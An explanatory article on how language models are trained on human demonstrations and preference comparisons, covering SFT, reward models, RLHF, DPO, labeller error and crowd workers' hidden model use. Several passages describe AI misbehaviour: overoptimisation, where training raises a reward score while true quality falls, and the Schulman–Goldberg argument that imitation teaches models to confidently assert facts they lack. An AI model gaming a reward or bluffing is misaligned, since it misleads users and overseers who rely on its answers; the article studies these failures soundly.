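# Human Demonstrations and Human Preferences as Training Targets for Language Models

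## How models are trained on written answers and on preferences

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To turn one into an assistant that answers questions, developers train it further on human judgement, which they collect in two main ways from *labellers*, who are usually paid contractors. Labellers can write good answers for the model to imitate, or they can read several of the model's answers and say which are better. An answer that a labeller writes is a *demonstration*, and a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better is a *comparison*.

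Written answers and preference judgements both supply a *target*, which is what training pushes the model's output towards. Labellers make mistakes, differ from one another, and know less than the model about some subjects. How much of this ends up in the model depends on the mathematics of the training method, which differs between the two kinds of data.

### What a pretrained model does with a question

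Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's large model GPT-3 could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it had been trained to predict the next word. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, since such a request might appear on a web page in a list of similar ones.

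The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, has a later example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, dated news items and scraps of web metadata. The fact that the user wanted is there. Pretraining simply gave the model no reason to stop after it. (Pretrained models have since become more flexible, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* notes, because developers now use better mixtures of data, so the contrast is less stark than it was.)

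Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch because pretraining optimises for the statistics of text, while the user wants a task done. For most tasks, developers can't train directly on the user's objective because nobody can write it down. The paper's example is a request for something funny, since no one has a formula for scoring humour. Developers therefore rely on people, who can produce or recognise a good answer without a formula.

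### Imitating demonstrations

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on demonstrations. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the labeller's answer with its $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average negative log-probability of the written answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

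In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert points out that this is the pretraining loss restricted to the tokens of the answer. The prompt adds no terms to the sum, but the model still takes it as input and, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, learns how it bears on the answer. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from places where the labeller's wording differs from what the model would have written.

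This formula has no term for correctness. If a labeller wrongly writes that the first crewed moon landing took place in 1968, the loss falls as the model moves probability towards "1968". Giving probability to a correct answer with different wording does not lower the loss, because the loss depends only on the probability of the labeller's text. The loss also weights every token equally, so the date counts no more than any "the" in the sentence.

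When many labellers write the demonstrations, the loss is lowest if the model gives each answer as often as the labellers do. So if 30% of labellers share a misconception, the model that fits their demonstrations best will state it in about 30% of its samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same example in *Direct Preference Optimization* to explain why they want something other than imitation. They argue that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but that nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

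The gap between matching text and answering well also appeared in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on both kinds of data. The team ran SFT for 16 passes over about 13,000 training prompts. The loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving, and the team continued.

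### Learning a score from comparisons

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the labeller preferred (the "winner") and the losing answer $y_l$. The winner need only be better than the other answer shown. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that a comparison can still be usable when both answers are wrong.

To get from such judgements to something a model can train on, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that score differences govern people's choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

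$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Because it gives each answer a single number, it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If labellers fall into two groups with opposite tastes, it can at best give each answer an average score that fits neither group.

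A *reward model* is a language model that estimates these scores. The developer typically takes the SFT model, swaps its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the collected comparisons. The loss for a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. This loss has no term for truth either. It falls when the reward model predicts what labellers chose, whatever their reasons.

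Training usually ignores how strongly a labeller preferred the chosen answer. In its early work, for instance, Anthropic collected judgements on an eight-point scale but reduced each to a win or loss. Meta added a term for strength of preference in Llama 2 and removed it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

The loss does not determine the zero point of the scale, so Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score means the reward model rates an answer above the average human-written one.

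### Training against the score

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer then trains the SFT model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of answers that the model itself generates. The right-hand term penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the new model closer to the SFT model.

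In each round, the model receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the penalty from the score. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the model generates text by picking discrete tokens, ordinary gradient descent can't work backwards from the score to the parameters. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, which in early work was mostly an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

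Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those that labellers compared, and without the penalty the language model may keep giving the same few high-scoring replies. Training that raises the score while true quality falls is called *overoptimisation*.

The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth seeing because it shows what preference training can and cannot do to a model. Fix one prompt, drop $x$ from the notation, and define

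$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the definition for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

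The first term on the right does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

At its optimum, RLHF re-weights answers that the SFT model could already give. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its score. A rare answer can become common, and when $\beta$ is small, a small score advantage can be enough. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$, at which a one-point advantage multiplies one answer's odds against another by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A training run of limited length may not get close to this optimum, so the formula is better read as showing which way training pushes the model than as describing the finished model.

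### Dropping the reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, follows from the same solution in a few lines. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the model under training in place of $\pi^*$, gives

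$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The developer needs the comparisons, the SFT model and the model being trained, and can use ordinary gradient descent. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the current model still ranks in the wrong order. This weighting seems to matter, because the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without it.

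DPO interprets labellers' choices using the same Bradley-Terry assumption as RLHF and aims at the same optimum. In practice, RLHF keeps generating new answers during training and scores them with the reward model, while DPO in its basic form uses only the pairs in the dataset. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected answer's likelihood drops faster.

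*Preference training* covers both methods, and anything else that learns from comparisons.

### One prompt through both routes

Take a prompt from Lambert's lecture: explain in one sentence why the sky is blue.

To produce a demonstration, a labeller reads this prompt and some instructions, then writes an answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. Suppose the labeller writes, "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches us from all over the sky." SFT then raises the probability of those tokens in that order, which also trains the model towards the answer's length, tone and avoidance of technical terms. If the labeller had believed that the sky reflects the sea and written that instead, SFT would have raised the probability of that answer in the same way.

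To collect a comparison, the developer first has the SFT model produce some answers. In Lambert's pair, one answer attributes the sky's blue colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other attributes it to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The labeller only has to pick the better answer, without writing anything.

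OpenAI's contractors saw the prompt beside one answer at a time, rated each answer from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On another page, they ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each prompt came with four to nine answers, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, minus any ties. Their judgments also depended on the instructions. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order in the final evaluation.

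As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the SFT model gives the vague answer nine times as often as the precise one, and that the reward model, after training on many comparisons, scores the precise answer 2 points higher. Under Bradley-Terry, labellers would pick the precise answer 88% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the solution above multiplies the odds of the precise answer over the vague one by $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its share of the two from 10% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$, its share rises to 86%. DPO aims at the same shares without computing the scores.

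A labeller provides much more information in a demonstration than in a comparison. A demonstration specifies an entire sentence and can contain something the model would hardly ever have produced. A single comparison carries at most one bit, and a strict ranking of nine answers carries at most about 18 bits. However, a comparison includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration never does, and it applies to the whole answer, whereas SFT works token by token.

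### The usual order of stages

Developers usually use both kinds of training. The InstructGPT recipe was SFT on demonstrations, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model, and this order became standard. Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe later changes in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. By 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning on such problems became central in 2025 with R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Several of the 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, each with SFT and reinforcement learning, and merge them into one.

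SFT still comes early in most of these recipes, but not all. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, then used R1-Zero to seed the training of R1. For MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026), Microsoft started three specialist reinforcement learning runs from a base model and used SFT only afterwards, to consolidate their results.

The share of the work done by human labellers has changed more than the order of the training stages. InstructGPT's demonstrations came from people, whereas the roughly one million SFT examples used to train Tülu 3 came mostly from other language models, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*. How much of the comparison data for the newest commercial models comes from human judgement and how much from AI is not public. The training losses are the same whoever supplies the data, so a model learns from errors in model-written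 demonstrations the same way it learns from errors in human-written ones.

Because preference training comes after SFT, it also depends heavily on the demonstrations. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes most of the answers that labellers compare. RLHF starts from the SFT model, the reward model commonly does too, and the penalty measures distance from it. An experiment that compares demonstrations with preferences is therefore nearly always comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by preference training, so it can measure only how much the labellers' comparisons add.

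## What would make a written answer a reliable target

Neither SFT nor preference training has a term for correctness, so the developer has to decide what the labellers' answers should match. Until then, the developer can't tell whether two labellers who wrote different answers to the same prompt both did the job well or one of them made a mistake.

### What the answer should match

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that labellers can play three roles. In the role Coyne calls *extension*, they stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. In this role, the right answer is the one the designers would have given, and the designers have no reason not to overrule a labeller they disagree with.

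In the *evidence* role, labellers tell the designers something the designers did not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether people find the swear words in a pop song offensive. Labellers who give evidence about facts need some expertise or first-hand knowledge, while those who give evidence about a community's views usually only need to be a representative sample of that community.

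In the *authority* role, labellers settle a question because of who they are, regardless of what they know. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single contractor has no such authority, but on Coyne's account a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to give it that power.

These roles lead to different verdicts when labellers disagree. Suppose two labellers each answer three prompts. The first is a question about how much paracetamol a healthy adult can safely take in a day. One labeller writes 4 grams, the usual limit, and the other writes 8 grams. The second is a request for a message congratulating a colleague on a promotion. One labeller writes a gushing message and the other a restrained one. The third is a question about whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the labellers give opposite answers.

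| Prompt | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | At least one labeller departs from what the designers believe | At least one labeller is wrong | The role does not fit, since no vote makes 8 grams safe |
| Congratulations | An error if the designers have a house style | No error if the target is what users like | No error, though hardly worth a vote |
| Eating meat | An error if the designers have a policy | An error only if there is a moral fact to get right | No error, since each answer is a vote |

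Awkwardly, extension would make the labeller who wrote 4 grams in answer to the paracetamol prompt wrong if the designers believed the limit was 8. Coyne recommends the evidence role for questions like this because designers usually know no more about dosage than a competent labeller does. For tone, Coyne prefers extension, partly because the company owns the product and has a reputation to protect. Coyne thinks extension or authority can be suitable, but evidence can't, where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter.

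Developers have made different choices here, often without stating them. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with their labels less than 75% of the time. In its early work, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them on agreement. Coyne classes these workers' judgments as evidence. Coyne also finds confusion within single projects. OpenAI told labellers to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not by whose standard, so some may have applied company policy and others their own standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labellers so often disagree. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

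### Whether the roles fit written answers

Coyne writes about preference data, but the scheme extends easily to demonstrations. Part of Coyne's case for reading InstructGPT this way concerns demonstrations. Applicants had to write answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI's researchers graded each answer to give the applicant a "demonstration score".

Evidence and authority carry over less well to written answers because these are hard to compare and count. It is clear whether two labellers agree when they choose between answers A and B, but if each writes a paragraph about paracetamol, the paragraphs will almost never be the same, so somebody has to decide whether they agree in substance. Writing a paragraph also involves several decisions, including the dose, the tone and whether to add a warning about the liver. Coyne advises developers to separate such qualities and use a different role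 for each. That is feasible with ratings, but a labeller writing an answer has to decide them all together.

A developer can avoid some of this by requiring answers to follow a set form. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) fine-tuned models on 303 human responses to everyday dilemmas, and in one version each target began with "Yes" or "No" and continued with the person's reasons. The opening word is as easy to count as a vote, and the model can still learn to imitate the reasons.

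The largest difference is in how the training method combines conflicting answers. For questions of fact, Coyne thinks a majority verdict is defensible, along the lines of Condorcet's jury theorem. If nine labellers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A model trained with SFT to fit those labellers' demonstrations reproduces the split between their answers, so it stays at 70%. Reproducing the split makes more sense when the target is the spread of opinion in a community. It is odd for the authority role, since a legislature that divides 70 to 30 between two bills enacts only the one with majority support.

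So the roles carry over, but SFT combines answers in its own way, which suits some roles much better than others. A written answer is a reliable target for a given role if it meets the standard for that role, and if another qualified labeller's answer to the same prompt would have met it too.

### Four ways to miss the standard

Labellers can fall short of a standard in four ways, which need different remedies. They may make a slip, such as typing 40 grams instead of 4 when they know the paracetamol limit. They may vary, with one writing a single line and another adding two paragraphs of warnings. They may share a mistake, such as when most of them assume that a medicine sold in supermarkets must be safe at twice the stated dose. Or they may be unable to write the ideal answer, as most people would be if the prompt described a patient with liver disease who takes three other drugs.

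Slips are mostly *random error*. They have no common direction, so they tend to cancel out when many labels are averaged or put to a vote. Shared mistakes are *systematic error*. They do have a common direction, so collecting more labels only makes the model repeat them more consistently. The developer can also cause systematic error. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) notes that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias into labels, and there is also evidence that labellers pick up the biases of whoever wrote the instructions.

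Variation may not be an error, depending on the role. Inability is a different problem, because labellers can be careful and unanimous and still fall far short of the best possible answer. Developers often check quality by measuring how far labellers agree, which catches slips and variation but not mistakes that all the labellers share.

### Slips and shared mistakes in expert-checked answers

Companies rarely publish the demonstrations they train on, so most measurements come from similar kinds of human-written answers. In a detailed recent example, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited two text-to-SQL datasets that researchers use as tests. In such datasets, people write questions in English and the queries that answer them in SQL, a language for querying databases. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and the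 team checked every flag, then searched by hand for similar errors elsewhere. They found problems in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD had these problems even though its creators had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review.

Those rates count ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, so they overstate how often the person writing the answer got it wrong. A better estimate comes from a random sample of 100 items from BIRD's full development set, which the team corrected by hand. They changed the query in 41 items, and in some of those they also changed the question.

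Some errors are slips, such as a query in which the annotators gave latitude and longitude in the wrong order. Other errors repeat across items because they come from one misunderstanding. In three questions, the annotators treated K-12 enrolment as enrolment in grades 1 to 12, although the K stands for kindergarten. In nine others, they computed a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which overstates the age of anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. The annotators of a database of Californian schools had marked the column that separates schools from school districts as not useful, and at least five queries were wrong because they omitted it. About 58% of the faulty items in each dataset involved a misreading of the data or its layout. A second annotator working from the same column description would probably have made the same mistake, which may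 be why double-blind annotation didn't catch it.

A model may also have learned such errors. When Jin and colleagues corrected only the queries, three answers from one fine-tuned model went from right to wrong. In two of them, the model had left out the same keyword as the human annotators. This is weak evidence, because the model could have learned that omission from code anywhere on the web. The audit also covered only test sets, though the training sets are probably not much cleaner.

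Some crowd workers also don't pay attention. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people with language models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several, and had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to about $93. Short labels like these take much less effort than a written answer.

### Summaries that nobody wrote as summaries

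A written answer can also be a bad target if its author wrote it for a different purpose. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, examined two datasets long used to train and test summarisers. In CNN/DM, the "human summary" of each article is the set of bullet points that the news site published with it. In XSUM, it is the bold text at the top of a BBC story. Raters marked each summary as faithful to its article (1) or not (0). The XSUM references averaged 0.37, while an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with no examples in its prompt averaged 0.97.

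Journalists can reasonably open a news story with facts that the rest of the article never repeats, but this is a fault when the opening is used as a summary of the remaining text. Models reproduced this fault in their output. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSUM references into the prompt as examples, the GPT-3 model's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Pegasus, which its developers had fine-tuned on such references, scored 0.57.

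The team then hired freelance writers, kept those who did best in a trial round, and paid them 4 dollars an article for summaries of about 50 words. Raters scored these summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, compared with 0.64 for the original references across both datasets and 0.98 for the model's summaries. Paying competent writers for the right kind of summary therefore fixed most of the problem.

In blind comparisons between the freelancers' summaries and the model's, the evaluators split evenly overall but hardly agreed with one another about which was better. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. Individual evaluators had fairly stable tastes, but these differed from person to person. One evaluator had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words, yet chose the model's summaries, which copied heavily from the article,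 57% of the time. With 100 pairs, this isn't far from an even split, but it suggests that what a person writes can differ from what they would pick.

These results are from an early model. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a finding that people preferred model-written summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time. If so, even competent writers who understand the task may now write worse target answers than a model can.

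Something similar happened in medicine, where the writers' expertise was not in doubt. OpenAI scored answers to health questions on the HealthBench benchmark, and physicians working without AI scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the test may be a poor measure of their medical skill. This caveat matters less for training, because doctors paid to write chatbot demonstrations have to write in that style.

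### Answers that labellers did not write

A developer who pays for human-written answers may not get them. In June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at about a third on another platform, Prolific. The researchers then tried to discourage model use among 720 new workers. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when they told workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image so that nobody could copy the text. Of the 31 workers who showed the clearest signs of using a model, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

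The problem has not gone away. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed model-written answers. The true figure is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers noticed them most often and the team judges that reliable detection is not yet feasible. Six of the 44 said they had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently. (Nine of the 155 respondents also admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

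Whether a labeller's use of a language model harms the target depends on what the labeller is meant to provide. In the Prolific study, summaries that looked model-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those that looked human-written. Designers might welcome this help if they only want good summaries, but not if they want evidence about how people write or think.

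The pasted summaries were also much more alike, which makes shared errors more likely. Labellers who write their own answers will mostly make different mistakes, but if a third of them consult the same model, any mistake it makes consistently can appear in a third of the demonstrations. Labellers will then appear to agree more closely, so a check on agreement would make the data look better.

Openly using a model in place of people also gives mixed results. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that a version fine-tuned only on human-produced data did worse on certain benchmarks than one that also used answers from ChatGPT, though much of the human data consisted of older datasets fitted into templates. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), a model rebuilt about 55,000 question-and-answer pairs, and researchers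 checked 30 of them by hand. They found that 93% of the questions were clear, but only 60% of the answers were faithful to their sources. A sample of 30 is too small to give a precise rate, but it does show that a well-formed question doesn't guarantee a sound answer.

### What training does with a mixed set of answers

Suppose labellers' answers to some kind of prompt are 70% good, 20% mediocre and 10% poor. An SFT model that fits them perfectly will reproduce that mixture if the developer samples from it without adjustment. More demonstrations from the same labellers would bring a model closer to these proportions but wouldn't improve them.

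Now suppose that the developer has a reward model that scores good answers 2, mediocre ones 1 and poor ones 0. At the optimum of RLHF with $\beta = 1$, multiplying each old probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives the three kinds of answer weights in the ratio

$$0.7\,e^{2} : 0.2\,e^{1} : 0.1\,e^{0} \;\approx\; 5.17 : 0.54 : 0.10.$$

Dividing the weights by their total gives about 89% good, 9% mediocre and 2% poor. With $\beta = 0.5$, the good share rises to 96%. The labellers wrote nothing new in either case, so all the improvement comes from the scores.

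It is less clear how much a 10% share of poor answers matters in practice. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and finance. The fine-tuned models came close to the original only when at least 90% of the data was correct. When correct answers were scarce, subtle errors, which a quick read-through can miss, tended to do more harm than obvious ones. However, GPT-4o was already a finished assistant, so poor answers could degrade it more than they would a pretrained model, and the 90% figure shouldn't be read as a general threshold.

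### Filtering the demonstrations instead

One could object that none of this requires a reward model or reinforcement learning, because the developer could remove the bad demonstrations and run SFT on the rest. Removing only the poor answers would leave 78% good and 22% mediocre. Removing the mediocre ones as well would leave only good answers, which is better than the 89% from reweighting.

The objection is mathematically right. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing bad examples as a form of reward-weighted SFT, in which each remaining example is weighted in proportion to its reward and examples without a positive reward get zero weight. With the same scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total weights of good, mediocre and bad answers are 1.4, 0.2 and 0, so the model would learn to give 87.5% good answers and 12.5% mediocre ones, which is very close to the RLHF result.

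But filtering needs scores too. A person or program has to tell the good demonstrations from the poor ones, so filtered SFT combines imitation with judgement. The objection therefore shows that a developer can use judgements without reinforcement learning, but not that written answers are enough by themselves. The result also depends on the judge. Suppose a filter passes 90% of the good answers, half of the mediocre ones and a fifth of the poor ones. The remaining data is 84% good, 13% mediocre and 3% poor, and a quarter of the original data is gone.

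Discarding weaker demonstrations can also hurt a model by leaving it less data to learn from. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes agents that learned the video game StarCraft II from recorded human games by behaviour cloning, which Chaudhari and colleagues note is the reinforcement-learning name for the kind of imitation that SFT performs. Restricting the data to better games improved its quality, but the agents generalised less well because the dataset was smaller. The researchers therefore trained on all the games first, then continued on top-tier games alone with a lower learning rate. A developer could do the same with demonstrations.

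Filtering works best where something can check the answers. *QUEST* (2026) describes a set of model-written research tasks, with generated programs to evaluate the answers and several rounds of filtering. In a hand-checked sample of what remained, 96–99% of the tasks and scoring rubrics passed. The researchers also compared 110 of the programs' verdicts with human ones and found two errors, both wrong answers that the programs had accepted. Accepting a bad answer is more harmful in a filter than rejecting a good one, which only loses data, because the bad answer becomes a training target.

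Even with a reward model or a checker, filtering may not match reinforcement learning. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on filtered samples is simple and fairly successful but tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, especially on reasoning. These methods mostly filter model-written answers, so the gap can't simply be due to a shortage of good human demonstrations.

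Neither method removes mistakes that the judge also makes. Suppose the poor answers in the example contain a popular misconception that the judge shares, so they get a score of 2. Reweighting then produces 80% good answers, 8% mediocre and 11% poor, which makes the misconception slightly more common than in the demonstrations. A filter that keeps only answers with a score of 2 does a little worse, with 12.5% poor answers. Filtering also can't find an ideal answer that none of the labellers could write.

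## When the writer and the model know different things

A demonstration can be a poor target even if every word is true. Suppose a labeller is asked "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and correctly answers "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned that film, SFT still trains the model to give that answer, and the model may learn to name a film even when it has no basis for the name.

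The example comes from a lecture that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave on 19 April 2023, which UC Berkeley released as the Berkeley Talks episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and credited it to Schulman. If they are right, imitation has a fault that better labellers can't fix.

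### The argument step by step

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of facts from its training text. Fine-tuning then teaches it a function that reads from this graph and outputs words. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, a demonstration that answers "Sci-Fi" trains the model to report what is there. If the graph lacks the Han Solo film, there is nothing to report. (To say that a model "knows" a fact here means only that it can produce the right answer from what it picked up in pretraining.)

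Labellers can tell whether they know a fact themselves, but not whether the model has learned it, so their demonstrations mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't. SFT trains the model to reproduce both kinds alike, and the loss is largest on the facts it hasn't learned.

In Goldberg's argument, the effect of training on answers the model didn't know depends on whether it generalises from them. He accepts that it may simply memorise each question and answer, which he regards as harmless but not very useful, because developers want a model that can answer questions outside the training set. If it does generalise, it learns to produce something that looks like an answer without having the fact. In Goldberg's words, "supervised training teaches the model to lie", although "bluff" might be a better word, since the argument doesn't require an intention to deceive.

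Goldberg limits this argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply to a summary, where all the facts should come from the text in the prompt, or to a story, which is meant to be invented. He also writes that the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. The loss formula shows that SFT rewards the labeller's fact either way, but only an experiment can show how far a model will memorise and how far it will generalise.

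The reverse problem occurs when the labeller writes "I don't know" but the model does know the answer. SFT then trains the model to withhold it. Schulman mentioned this problem in his lecture, and Goldberg describes it for models that learn from another model's answers. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's output, the two models also know different facts, so the small model learns to state things it has no basis for and to abstain wherever the large one did. Switching from human-written to model-written demonstrations therefore doesn't remove the problem, and a more knowledgeable teacher could make it worse.

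### A thousand questions

Suppose SFT uses 1,000 question-answer pairs with correct answers, and the model already knows 600 of the facts. SFT trains the model to report what it knows on those 600 questions and to assert answers it doesn't know on the other 400. If it learns to answer everything and then gets 1,000 new questions of the same difficulty, it will give 600 right answers and 400 invented ones, ignoring lucky guesses, all in the same confident style.

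Now let the labeller be less well informed and more honest. The labeller knows 800 of the answers and writes "I don't know" for the other 200. If the labeller's knowledge is unrelated to the model's, the 1,000 examples divide as follows:

| | Labeller writes the answer | Labeller writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | 480: reports what it has | 120: withholds what it has |
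| Model lacks the fact | 320: asserts without knowledge | 80: abstains correctly |

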